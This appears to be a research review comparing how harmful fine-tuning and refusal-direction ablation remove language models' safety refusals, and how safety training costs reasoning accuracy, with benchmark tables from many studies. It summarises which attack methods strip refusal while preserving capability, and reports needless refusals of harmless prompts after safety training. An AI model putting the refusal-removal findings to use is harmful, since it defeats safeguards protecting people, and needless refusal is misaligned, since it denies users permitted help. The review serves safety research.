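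In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model and computed how each update would shift its activations on harmful requests. As training went on, the share of the shift's length that lay along the original refusal directions rose from 12% to 46%. They conclude that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss of refusal, because training acts on the refusal directions in particular. But by Pythagoras's theorem, a shift with 46% of its length along those directions still has √(1 − 0.46²) = 89% of its length at right angles to them. That part may be harmless, but it is large enough that it could cause side effects.

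### The first capability scores

In 2023, Qi and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were still competent. They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and programming. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The unmodified model scored 8.00.

| Training data | MT-Bench score afterwards | Harmful requests that got the most harmful rating |
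|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 7.46 | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 obedience examples with no openly harmful content | 6.62 | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers | 6.68 | 5.5% → 31.8% |

The model trained on harmful examples kept most of its general ability and still beat the largest Llama 2 chat model, which scored 6.86. The other two fell to about the level of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

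Harmless instruction data lowered the score, as Qi and colleagues expected it could. GPT-3.5 Turbo owed its ability to high-quality instruction data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and further training on a different instruction set could make it worse. An older, weaker OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca answers, so learning to imitate them plausibly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In these three models, the harmful examples removed the most refusal but lowered MT-Bench scores the least, so the drop in scores didn't track the amount of refusal removed. It didn't track the number of examples either, because the 10 obedience examples lowered scores about as much as Alpaca did. However, MT-Bench measures conversation quality at least as much as reasoning, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

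The researchers also gave the model trained on harmful examples seven tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal questions. Its scores rose on all three tasks with free-form answers and fell on all four that required a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a list. The largest fall was from 70.9% to 59.8%, on a yes-or-no task about causality. The training may have made the model worse at giving short answers in a fixed format, which would lower its score on any multiple-choice test even if its reasoning were intact.

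### The same harmful data, six training methods

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on one set of harmful examples, using six methods in turn. They report each model's average score on four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, a set of yes-or-no reading questions and a set of questions about everyday physical common sense. The results for three of the methods, in per cent, were:

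| Model | Unedited | LoRA | A variant of LoRA | A preference-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4 | 67.7 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.4 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| GLM-4 9B | 78.2 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 | 76.3 |

LoRA lowered scores by an average of 6.2 points, far more than sampling error on tests of this size. The variant was in the same tier as LoRA for removing refusal but lowered scores by only 0.7 points. The preference-training method removed the most refusal of the six and lowered scores by 1.1 points. So a model can lose most of its refusal without losing much ability, and removing refusal does not in itself explain LoRA's larger drop.

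Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 kept its refusals under LoRA, which makes its small loss less impressive. But when Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, it gave harmful answers to 69% of one set of harmful requests. How well a model resists harmful fine-tuning must therefore depend partly on the training data or on how researchers measure harm.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in scores after LoRA fine-tuning to a slight decline in following instructions, not to weaker knowledge or reasoning. The averages are not enough to test this explanation, because an 8.7-point fall in the average of four tests could come from a fall of 8.7 points on each test or of about 35 points on GSM8K alone.

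### How far the score can fall

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they tried many versions of the attack and kept the most harmful resulting model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for specific and convincing answers. Every model averaged more than 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

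All 21 models could therefore lose most of their refusal while keeping at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro score. That limit is loose. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so it could lose almost 6 points and still qualify. With only 560 questions on the test, chance alone could separate two runs by nearly 6 points. Choosing among many versions also favours those that got lucky on the ability test, so the true losses may be a little larger than measured.

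The worst losses came when Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and kept whichever version was most harmful. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% after full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. Changes in answer format don't seem to explain the drop. When the researchers had a language model regrade answers from a range of attacked models, its grades matched those of the original text-matching program 98.4% of the time.

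There were also milder trade-offs between ability and refusal. Raising the limit on lost ability from 10% to 20% allowed more harmful versions, especially of two smaller Qwen3 models. For those models, removing the last of the refusal reduced ability more than removing the first part did. Hossain and colleagues argue that a refusal score means little unless a study also limits the loss of ability, because a badly damaged model that complies with everything is of little use to an attacker.

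MMLU-Pro was the only ability test in their main experiments. They justify this by noting that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on separate tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions each also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. This is good evidence that large losses on MMLU-Pro extend to other abilities. But it doesn't show that mathematics scores hold up whenever MMLU-Pro scores do, which would have to be true to conclude that fine-tuning does little damage to reasoning ability.

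### Scores without a starting point

Asif and Amiri report mathematics scores for five models after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. They compare ordinary LoRA with their own method, RefusalGuard, which penalises changes along the refusal directions. The figures are in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K, LoRA | GSM8K, RefusalGuard | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
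| Gemma 2 2B | 65.6 | 55.2 | 72.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.5 | 63.5 | 74.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |

The tables give no GSM8K scores for the unedited models, so we can't calculate how much the harmful fine-tuning reduced accuracy. A baseline from another paper doesn't solve this. For example, *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) gives a score of 80.3% for an unedited Qwen2.5 7B, which would suggest a loss of 7.8 points, but differences in prompts and scoring could easily produce a gap of that size.

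The models that kept their refusals scored 9 to 10 points lower than those that lost them. Ten harmful examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, so RefusalGuard probably damaged the models' mathematics rather than LoRA improving it. Asif and Amiri accept that their method does some harm but say it isn't catastrophic forgetting, a term they reserve for a near-complete collapse.

Asif and Amiri's scores also have a problem. The paper defines exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, but on GSM8K exact match is higher than accuracy for every model and method. This shouldn't be possible if both measures work as described.

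### Is the harmful content to blame?

None of these studies trained a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless examples, with answers of similar length and style, to isolate the effect of harmful content. But several measured how much harmless fine-tuning lowered scores, and the drops ranged from zero to more than a third of the score.

The largest loss comes from *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained two models to plan tasks with a fixed catalogue of software tools. On 100 multiple-choice questions from general tests, a Gemma model fell from 84% to 67% and a Qwen3 model from 75% to 46%. The sample is small, but the Gemma model's drop is very unlikely to be chance. It lost 21 questions it had previously got right and gained 4, a net loss of 17 with a standard error of about √25 = 5. A correction with a quarter of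 the rank lowered Gemma's score almost as much, to 69%.

By contrast, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) found no loss after training Qwen3-8B on 42,000 examples of a narrow task, classifying text about cyberattacks with a one-token answer. The model's MMLU-Pro score went from 59.5% to 59.6%, whereas Hossain and colleagues recorded a 41-point fall for the same model on the same test. Long training on a narrow task therefore doesn't have to damage a model, even when the answers are one token long.

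Two other studies measured ability in models that had lost refusal behavior after training on harmless data. In *Attack via Overfitting*, GSM8K scores fell in eight of ten models. The average change across all ten was −2.1 points, and the largest drop was 4.9 points. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three speech-input models on BIG-Bench Hard, the easier predecessor of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Their scores changed by −5.3, −4.0 and +0.7 points. In the model that lost 5.3 points, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 53 points on one test.

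These losses overlap with those from harmful data, so a loss of this size doesn't require harmful content. Harmful content may also add little to the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained all six versions of each model on the same harmful examples, so the content can't explain why the average change ranged from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.0.

TamperBench comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Hossain and colleagues ran harmful and harmless fine-tuning on the same models with the same tests. They report that harmless training weakened refusal with minimal loss of ability. However, it weakened refusal much less than malicious attacks did. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless training and 0.85 after the attacks. The two kinds of data weren't matched for length or style, and the 10% limit on lost ability would have hidden any large difference in how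 much ability each removed.

### Fine-tuning compared with ablation

The best available comparison uses two models whose starting scores on GSM8K were nearly the same in two separate studies. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, Llama 2 7B lost 0.4 points and Llama 3 8B lost 1.6. In *Attack via Overfitting*, fine-tuning lowered their scores from 22.4% to 19.6% and from 74.8% to 70.6%, respectively. Each model lost about 2.5 points more from fine-tuning than from ablation. This favours ablation, but sampling error could account for a gap of this size in either model, and the fine-tuning used harmless data rather than harmful examples.

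Results for Llama 3.1 also suggest that fine-tuning on harmful examples harms reasoning more than ablation does. Kabir and Tiganj's ablated version changed by less than 2 points on GSM8K, GPQA and competition mathematics, while Zhang and colleagues' LoRA version lost 8.7 points on their four-test average. But the other two methods in the table above left Llama 3.1 with slightly higher scores than before. Ablation can also cause large losses, as when one of Young's edits lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.8 points.

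For ordinary chat models, directional ablation probably preserves slightly more reasoning ability than fine-tuning does, at least typically. How either method is implemented matters more than which one is used, since both can lower scores by a point or less and both can do serious damage to reasoning. This judgement assumes that the two methods remove refusal equally. The studies used different harmful requests and judges, so a harmful score of 70% in one may not match 70% in another.

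For reasoning models, the order could be reversed, with ablation lowering scores more than fine-tuning does. The reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated, including GPT-OSS-20B, usually lost 5 to 30% of their scores on hard tests, while the gpt-oss model that Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned at OpenAI kept its scores. But the two studies used different tests, and OpenAI has far more expertise in training its own models than most people who fine-tune them. Applying each edit separately to the same reasoning model and testing both versions on the same hard problems would show whether the difference is real.

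## How much reasoning does safety training cost, and can the cost be avoided?

Safety training has reduced reasoning models' accuracy by up to about two-thirds, though in some cases the loss was too small to measure. The largest losses came from training all of a model's weights on short refusals that followed a fixed pattern. Other methods have produced about as much refusal with little or no loss of accuracy, so most of the loss seems to come from how researchers train the model rather than from refusal itself.

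### The alignment tax in chat models

Researchers worried about this cost before reasoning models existed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term "alignment tax" for the possibility that aligned models would be weaker than unaligned ones. The researchers tested this with a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, so this is weak evidence about how refusal training affects ability.

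OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that models trained with RLHF did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, everyday common sense and translation. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original training text greatly reduced the losses, and human raters liked the replies just as much. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found "severe" losses in small models but not in large ones. After RLHF, its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them.

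Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the tax as it built up in a model with 3 billion parameters. As training raised the reward, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and LoRA. Nearly all of them lost to a simple average of the weights from before and after RLHF:

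W = (1 − α)W_before + αW_after

α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value restores more of the old abilities but loses more of the reward. All of this work predates reasoning models, so none of the tests required a long chain of thought.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning can weaken refusal, which gives developers a reason to add safety training after reasoning training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched long reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. The models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points more often with reasoning on, although the smallest difference could be due to chance.

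Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what the added safety training costs. They started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies, going through the data five times. One version learned from DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every reply has the same short piece of reasoning and then a refusal. The other learned from part of SafeChain, a dataset whose replies include long chains of thought. The results, in per cent, were:

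| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal's thousand short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers and halved the model's average accuracy. On AIME, the model went from solving 12 of the 30 problems to solving 4. All three falls in accuracy are too large to put down to chance, and the model ended up less accurate than the chat model it had been before reasoning training.

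The evidence for a loss from SafeChain is weaker. The average score fell by 7.1 points, but the drops of 3 questions on AIME and 14 on GPQA could be due to chance, and the drop of 21 on MATH-500 is only slightly larger than chance would explain. SafeChain also restored much less safety, with the model still giving harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same chat model, using GPQA as the only reasoning test:

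| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful score before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. After SafeChain training, the distilled model answered only two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, but its safety also improved only slightly. LIMO's score fell 8 points after SafeChain training, and it became no safer. A drop of that size could be chance, but if it is real, training on safety data can reduce a model's reasoning ability without making it safer.

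### The disagreement over SafeChain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that their dataset preserved reasoning, but Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict this. To build the dataset, Jiang and colleagues generated five answers to each request with a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They kept only the requests for which a safety classifier approved all five answers, which left 40,000 examples. They then trained two smaller models, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on these examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on safe answers to the same requests from GPT-3.5, a chat model that doesn't write a separate chain of thought.

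| Model and training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Safe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no safety training | 81.0 | 83.4 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 79.5 | 83.6 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 75.7 | 79.4 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| 8B, no safety training | 74.1 | 86.6 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 74.1 | 83.2 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 69.7 | 70.0 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

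The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Training on SafeChain did little damage to reasoning in all three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including the one that Huang and colleagues tested. The larger losses were in s1.1 and LIMO. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage to the distilled model because a model from the same family had written the data. But after SafeChain training, every model still gave harmful answers to many harmful requests, so neither paper shows that SafeChain can make a model reliably safe without weakening its reasoning.

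Some of Jiang and colleagues' other scores are hard to believe. After SafeChain training, the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 39.0% to 63.4%. Safety examples are unlikely to teach math or programming. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.6% on HumanEval for the same 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, so the low starting score of 39.0% probably came from the test settings.

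### Possible causes of the loss

A loss like the one from DirectRefusal has several possible causes. Learning to refuse might conflict with reasoning, or training on short replies might teach the model to stop reasoning too early. The examples might be so unlike the model's own writing that learning to imitate them changes its weights a lot. Or the model might start refusing harmless questions, and those refusals are scored as wrong answers.

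Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggests that safety content alone doesn't cause the loss in reasoning. Both of their datasets paired the same requests with safe answers, but only the GPT-3.5 answers cut the programming score by more than half. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the GPT-3.5 answers also made the models much safer, and if refusal does conflict with reasoning, a model that refuses more should lose more reasoning ability.

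*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on needless refusal. Xie's team trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, whose replies reason from written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose replies follow three steps: understand the request, assess its harm, then respond. The reasoning column below gives the average score on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and all figures are in per cent.

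| Training data | Reasoning | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

The loss in reasoning did not match how often each method made the model refuse safe prompts. R1-ACT caused the fewest of these refusals but lowered reasoning almost as much as DirectRefusal did. STAR-1 caused as many as DirectRefusal but lowered reasoning less than half as much. The refusal counts come from XSTest, whose prompts are chosen to resemble harmful requests, and mathematics problems do not resemble such requests. Counting refusals on the reasoning tests themselves would settle whether needless refusal caused the loss.

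The level of safety reached doesn't explain the differences in reasoning loss either. All three datasets raised the share of safe answers to at least 98%, but the loss ranged from 17 to 39 points.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues suspected that the examples differed too much from the model's own writing. They tested this with distribution-grounded refinement, which has the model rewrite the training examples before learning from them. The model receives each example's reasoning and answer separately and rewrites each in its own words. A filter rejects rewrites that exceed 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and restores the original text. Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual.

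Training on examples in the model's own wording might help preserve reasoning because unlikely tokens add more to the training loss, −Σ ln p. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the loss, whereas one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. When someone else wrote the example, many of the unlikely tokens reflect that writer's style, and training changes the weights to reproduce it. In the model's own wording, most tokens are already likely, so more of the training goes into the decision to refuse.

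| Training data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT while keeping nearly all of the safety. It recovered little of it for STAR-1, where the model still scored almost 14 points below its starting level. Something other than unfamiliar wording must have caused that remaining loss, unless many of the rewrites were still unlike the model's usual reasoning.

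The researchers repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B, using AIME instead of MMLU-Pro. Average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones, so rewriting avoided 61% of the loss. But it also weakened protection against disguised harmful requests, reducing the share of safe answers from 91.6% to 82.0%.

Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning loss correlates with "distribution shift", but the way they measured shift makes a correlation almost inevitable. They compared each trained model's answers to MATH-500 problems with the original model's answers, and a model that has stopped solving the problems will write different answers whatever caused the damage. A better test kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as that share rose from none to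 all.

Rewriting helped in this experiment, but familiar wording may not be the only reason. DirectRefusal repeats one fixed piece of reasoning a thousand times, and rewriting it adds variety and may add length. A study could separate these effects by having a different model rewrite the examples with the same variety and length. If only the target model's own rewrites protected reasoning ability, familiarity would be the likely explanation.

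The size of the loss is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. The model's MATH-500 scores were similar before training, but afterward it scored 48.8% in one study and 74.4% in the other. The later study limited models to 5,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer, so some of the measured losses may reflect unfinished answers. Its scoring also seems to have missed some correct answers, since an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model scored only 60.4% on GSM8K, compared with 80.3% in *Attack via Overfitting*.

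Most of the examples may be unnecessary. Training on 10 of them raised the share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model can already recognize harmful requests and that safety training mainly activates this ability. But the ten-example models answered only 30 to 52% of the safe XSTest prompts, so the training taught them more to refuse in general than to tell harmful requests from safe ones.

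### Training in fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept DirectRefusal's short replies but restricted how training could change the weights. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than refusal requires. To check, they measured the stable rank of the change in each weight matrix of a 14-billion-parameter model:

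stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The singular values of a matrix are its strengths along separate directions, so the stable rank is roughly the number of strong directions. For example, four equal strengths of 2 give 16/4 = 4, while strengths of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 19/16, or about 1.2. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with stable ranks of around 40 to 100 in most layers. If a single direction can control most of a model's refusal, as Arditi and colleagues found, much of that change should be unnecessary.

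The researchers therefore used LoRA with a rank of one, which allows each trained matrix to change in only one direction. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, accuracy stayed close to the original, while safety was about as good as after full fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped slightly for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME and for the largest model on programming, and the smallest model improved. The training used the same short refusals, so short replies don't have to make a model worse at long reasoning.

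Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified linear model that has already mastered one task, standing for reasoning, and then learns another, standing for safety. The safety examples contain faint traces of the inputs that the reasoning task uses, but the correct output for those traces is always zero. Full training eventually learns to output zero for them, which erases the first task. A rank-one update uses up its only direction on the safety task and can't do this. If the rank is larger than the safety task needs, the damage is at most about

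C × (extra rank) / (stable rank of the reasoning task)

where C is a constant. An ability spread over many directions should therefore survive better than one concentrated in a few.

This explains how low-rank training could protect reasoning, but the mathematics assumes that refusal and reasoning use perpendicular directions, so it can't show whether they overlap in a real model.

Low-rank training doesn't always work, either. It gave a poor trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model tested on reading and common-sense questions. The researchers suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, but the much smaller model and different tests may also explain the result. LoRA also lowered chat models' scores in Zhang and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning experiments.

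### Reinforcement learning on safety

Reinforcement learning also avoids unfamiliar text, because the model learns from replies it wrote itself. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a reply earns a reward of 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards answers that fit a label marking the request as harmful or harmless, and adds a second reward for answers that are more helpful than the model's other attempts.

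Researchers call these "verifiable rewards", after the method that trains models on mathematics by checking their final answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define such a reward more strictly, as one that a simple fixed function can compute without a large model. Safety is harder to check than a mathematical answer, and several of these methods use another language model as the judge. The approach may also help when the goal is better reasoning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a way to achieve this without weakening existing safeguards.

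The most elaborate method is SAVeR², which Sun and colleagues published in November 2026. It begins with supervised training on 100 harmful prompts, then applies reinforcement learning to requests of moderate difficulty. GPT-4o grades each reply on four points: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any part of the reply is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful, such as a safe alternative. The training also includes mathematics, programming and other tasks to preserve abilities the model might otherwise lose.

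SAVeR² also adjusts updates that would harm reasoning. At each step, it computes one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. (A gradient lists how the training loss responds to each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.) If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, improving safety would make reasoning worse, so the method replaces the safety gradient with

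g_s′ = g_s − g_r(g_s·g_r)/|g_r|²

This is the same projection as in directional ablation, applied to a training update instead of an activation. For example, if the reasoning gradient is g_r = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), their dot product is −0.6. Removing the part of g_s that conflicts with reasoning leaves a corrected safety gradient of (0, 0.8). The projection is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for small steps and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

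Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR² with other methods on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning columns show the average score on AIME 2024, MATH-500, two programming tests and MMLU, and the safety columns show the share of safe replies to disguised harmful requests, all in per cent. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with a single reward for safe replies.

| Method | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 14B | Safe, 1.5B | Safe, 7B | Safe, 14B |
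|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.3 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| STAR-1 (supervised) | 43.5 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| AlphaAlign | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 93.2 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

SAVeR² made the models much safer without a measurable loss of reasoning, but a loss of a few points would be hard to detect. AIME has only 30 questions yet makes up a fifth of the average, so two separate runs have to differ by five to six points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Only AlphaAlign's 9-point loss in the largest model clearly exceeds that, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically protect reasoning.

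It's also unclear how much the gradient correction contributes. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500, and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out the mathematics and programming data had a similarly small effect. Even the complete method left the LiveCodeBench score 6 points below where it started.

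Training on STAR-1 lowered these models' reasoning scores by 2 to 5 points, compared with 17 points in Xie and colleagues' study. The models, tests and training settings differed, so we can't expect a dataset to lower every model's scores by the same amount.

Needless refusal remains a problem for SAVeR². Across three sets of harmless requests, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but the average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 99% to 96%. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the model trained without harmless requests, so the reasoning scores there probably come from that model too. It could still solve mathematics problems despite refusing almost half of the harmless requests, which is more evidence that needless refusal doesn't explain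 the losses elsewhere.

### Staying close to the original weights

Latif and colleagues tried to limit the damage by keeping the weights near their starting values. Their method, evolution strategies, creates 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scores them on safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights towards the better ones. An added term pulls the weights back towards the original model.

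They applied it to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, using only 30 training prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while the number of mathematics problems solved fell from 186 to 185 out of 200. Without the pull towards the original weights, the model solved 183 problems and 13.8% of its responses were unsafe, so the pull didn't preserve reasoning at the expense of safety.

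GRPO did worse in the same study, with 15.2% unsafe responses and 176 problems solved. That comparison is weak because GRPO used different amounts of data and computation, and because the researchers trained each version only once, so a difference of 10 problems could be chance. Their own method removed only about a third of the unsafe responses, so the result doesn't show that a much larger safety gain would come with as little loss of reasoning ability.

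### How much of the loss comes from safety itself

The loss is avoidable if even one method adds refusal without reducing reasoning, and the closest example comes from Xie and colleagues, who combined their rewritten examples with low-rank training. s1.1-7B's share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its average reasoning score went from 57.8% to 59.2%. Given the number of test questions, a true loss of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. Full fine-tuning on the original examples had lowered the same model's reasoning score by 39 points, so nearly all of that loss came from the choice of examples and training method.

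With the original examples, low-rank training left all three safety scores in that average unchanged. The settings were apparently too weak for those examples, so this run doesn't show what low-rank training achieves by itself. Xue and Mirzasoleiman partly fill that gap. They made models safer with the original short refusals, and the models kept most of their reasoning ability.

The evidence for s1.1-32B is less complete. Rewriting alone recovered 61% of its loss, so the training recipe caused at least that share. The remaining 8 points could come from safety itself, but the smaller model also had some loss left after rewriting with full fine-tuning, and that loss disappeared with low-rank training. Combining rewriting with low-rank training on the larger model would show whether its remaining loss is avoidable too.

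These findings also limit how far the 31-point loss in Huang and colleagues' main experiment applies to commercial models. They describe their procedure as a simplified version of how developers build reasoning models, and its last stage trains only on safety examples. DeepSeek's report on R1, which they quote, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Continuing to train on reasoning should make a collapse like the one from DirectRefusal much less likely.

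Sun and colleagues applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On one safety test, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. If they used all of MMLU's questions, the drop is probably real, but it is far smaller than the losses from short refusals. MMLU depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, so a harder test such as AIME would better measure how much reasoning ability a model of that size loses.

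## Is the cost symmetric between adding refusal and removing it?

There is probably no fixed relation between how much reasoning ability models lose when refusal is added and how much they lose when it is removed. In the experiment closest to a round-trip test, researchers taught chat models to refuse a subject and then to answer it again, and the models lost almost nothing either way. In other experiments, two models lost about four times as much from attempts to remove refusal as they had from adding it. None of these studies covers the most informative case, a reasoning model that loses a lot of accuracy in safety training and then has its refusal removed.

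### Two meanings of "symmetric"

Call a model's accuracy A before safety training, B after it, and C after someone removes the refusal. The safety tax is A − B and the removal cost is B − C. "Symmetric" can mean reversal, where removing refusal gives back whatever safety training took:

C = A

It can also mean equal cost, where both changes lower accuracy by about the same amount:

A − B = B − C

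Reversal and equal cost make opposite predictions. If safety training lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%, reversal predicts that removing refusal will raise it back to 70%, and equal cost predicts a further fall to 50%. Both can hold only if safety training left accuracy unchanged, because otherwise removing refusal would have to both undo the loss and repeat it. A model that scores 70% before safety training, after it, and after refusal removal fits both predictions, so its scores can't show which one would hold after a real loss.

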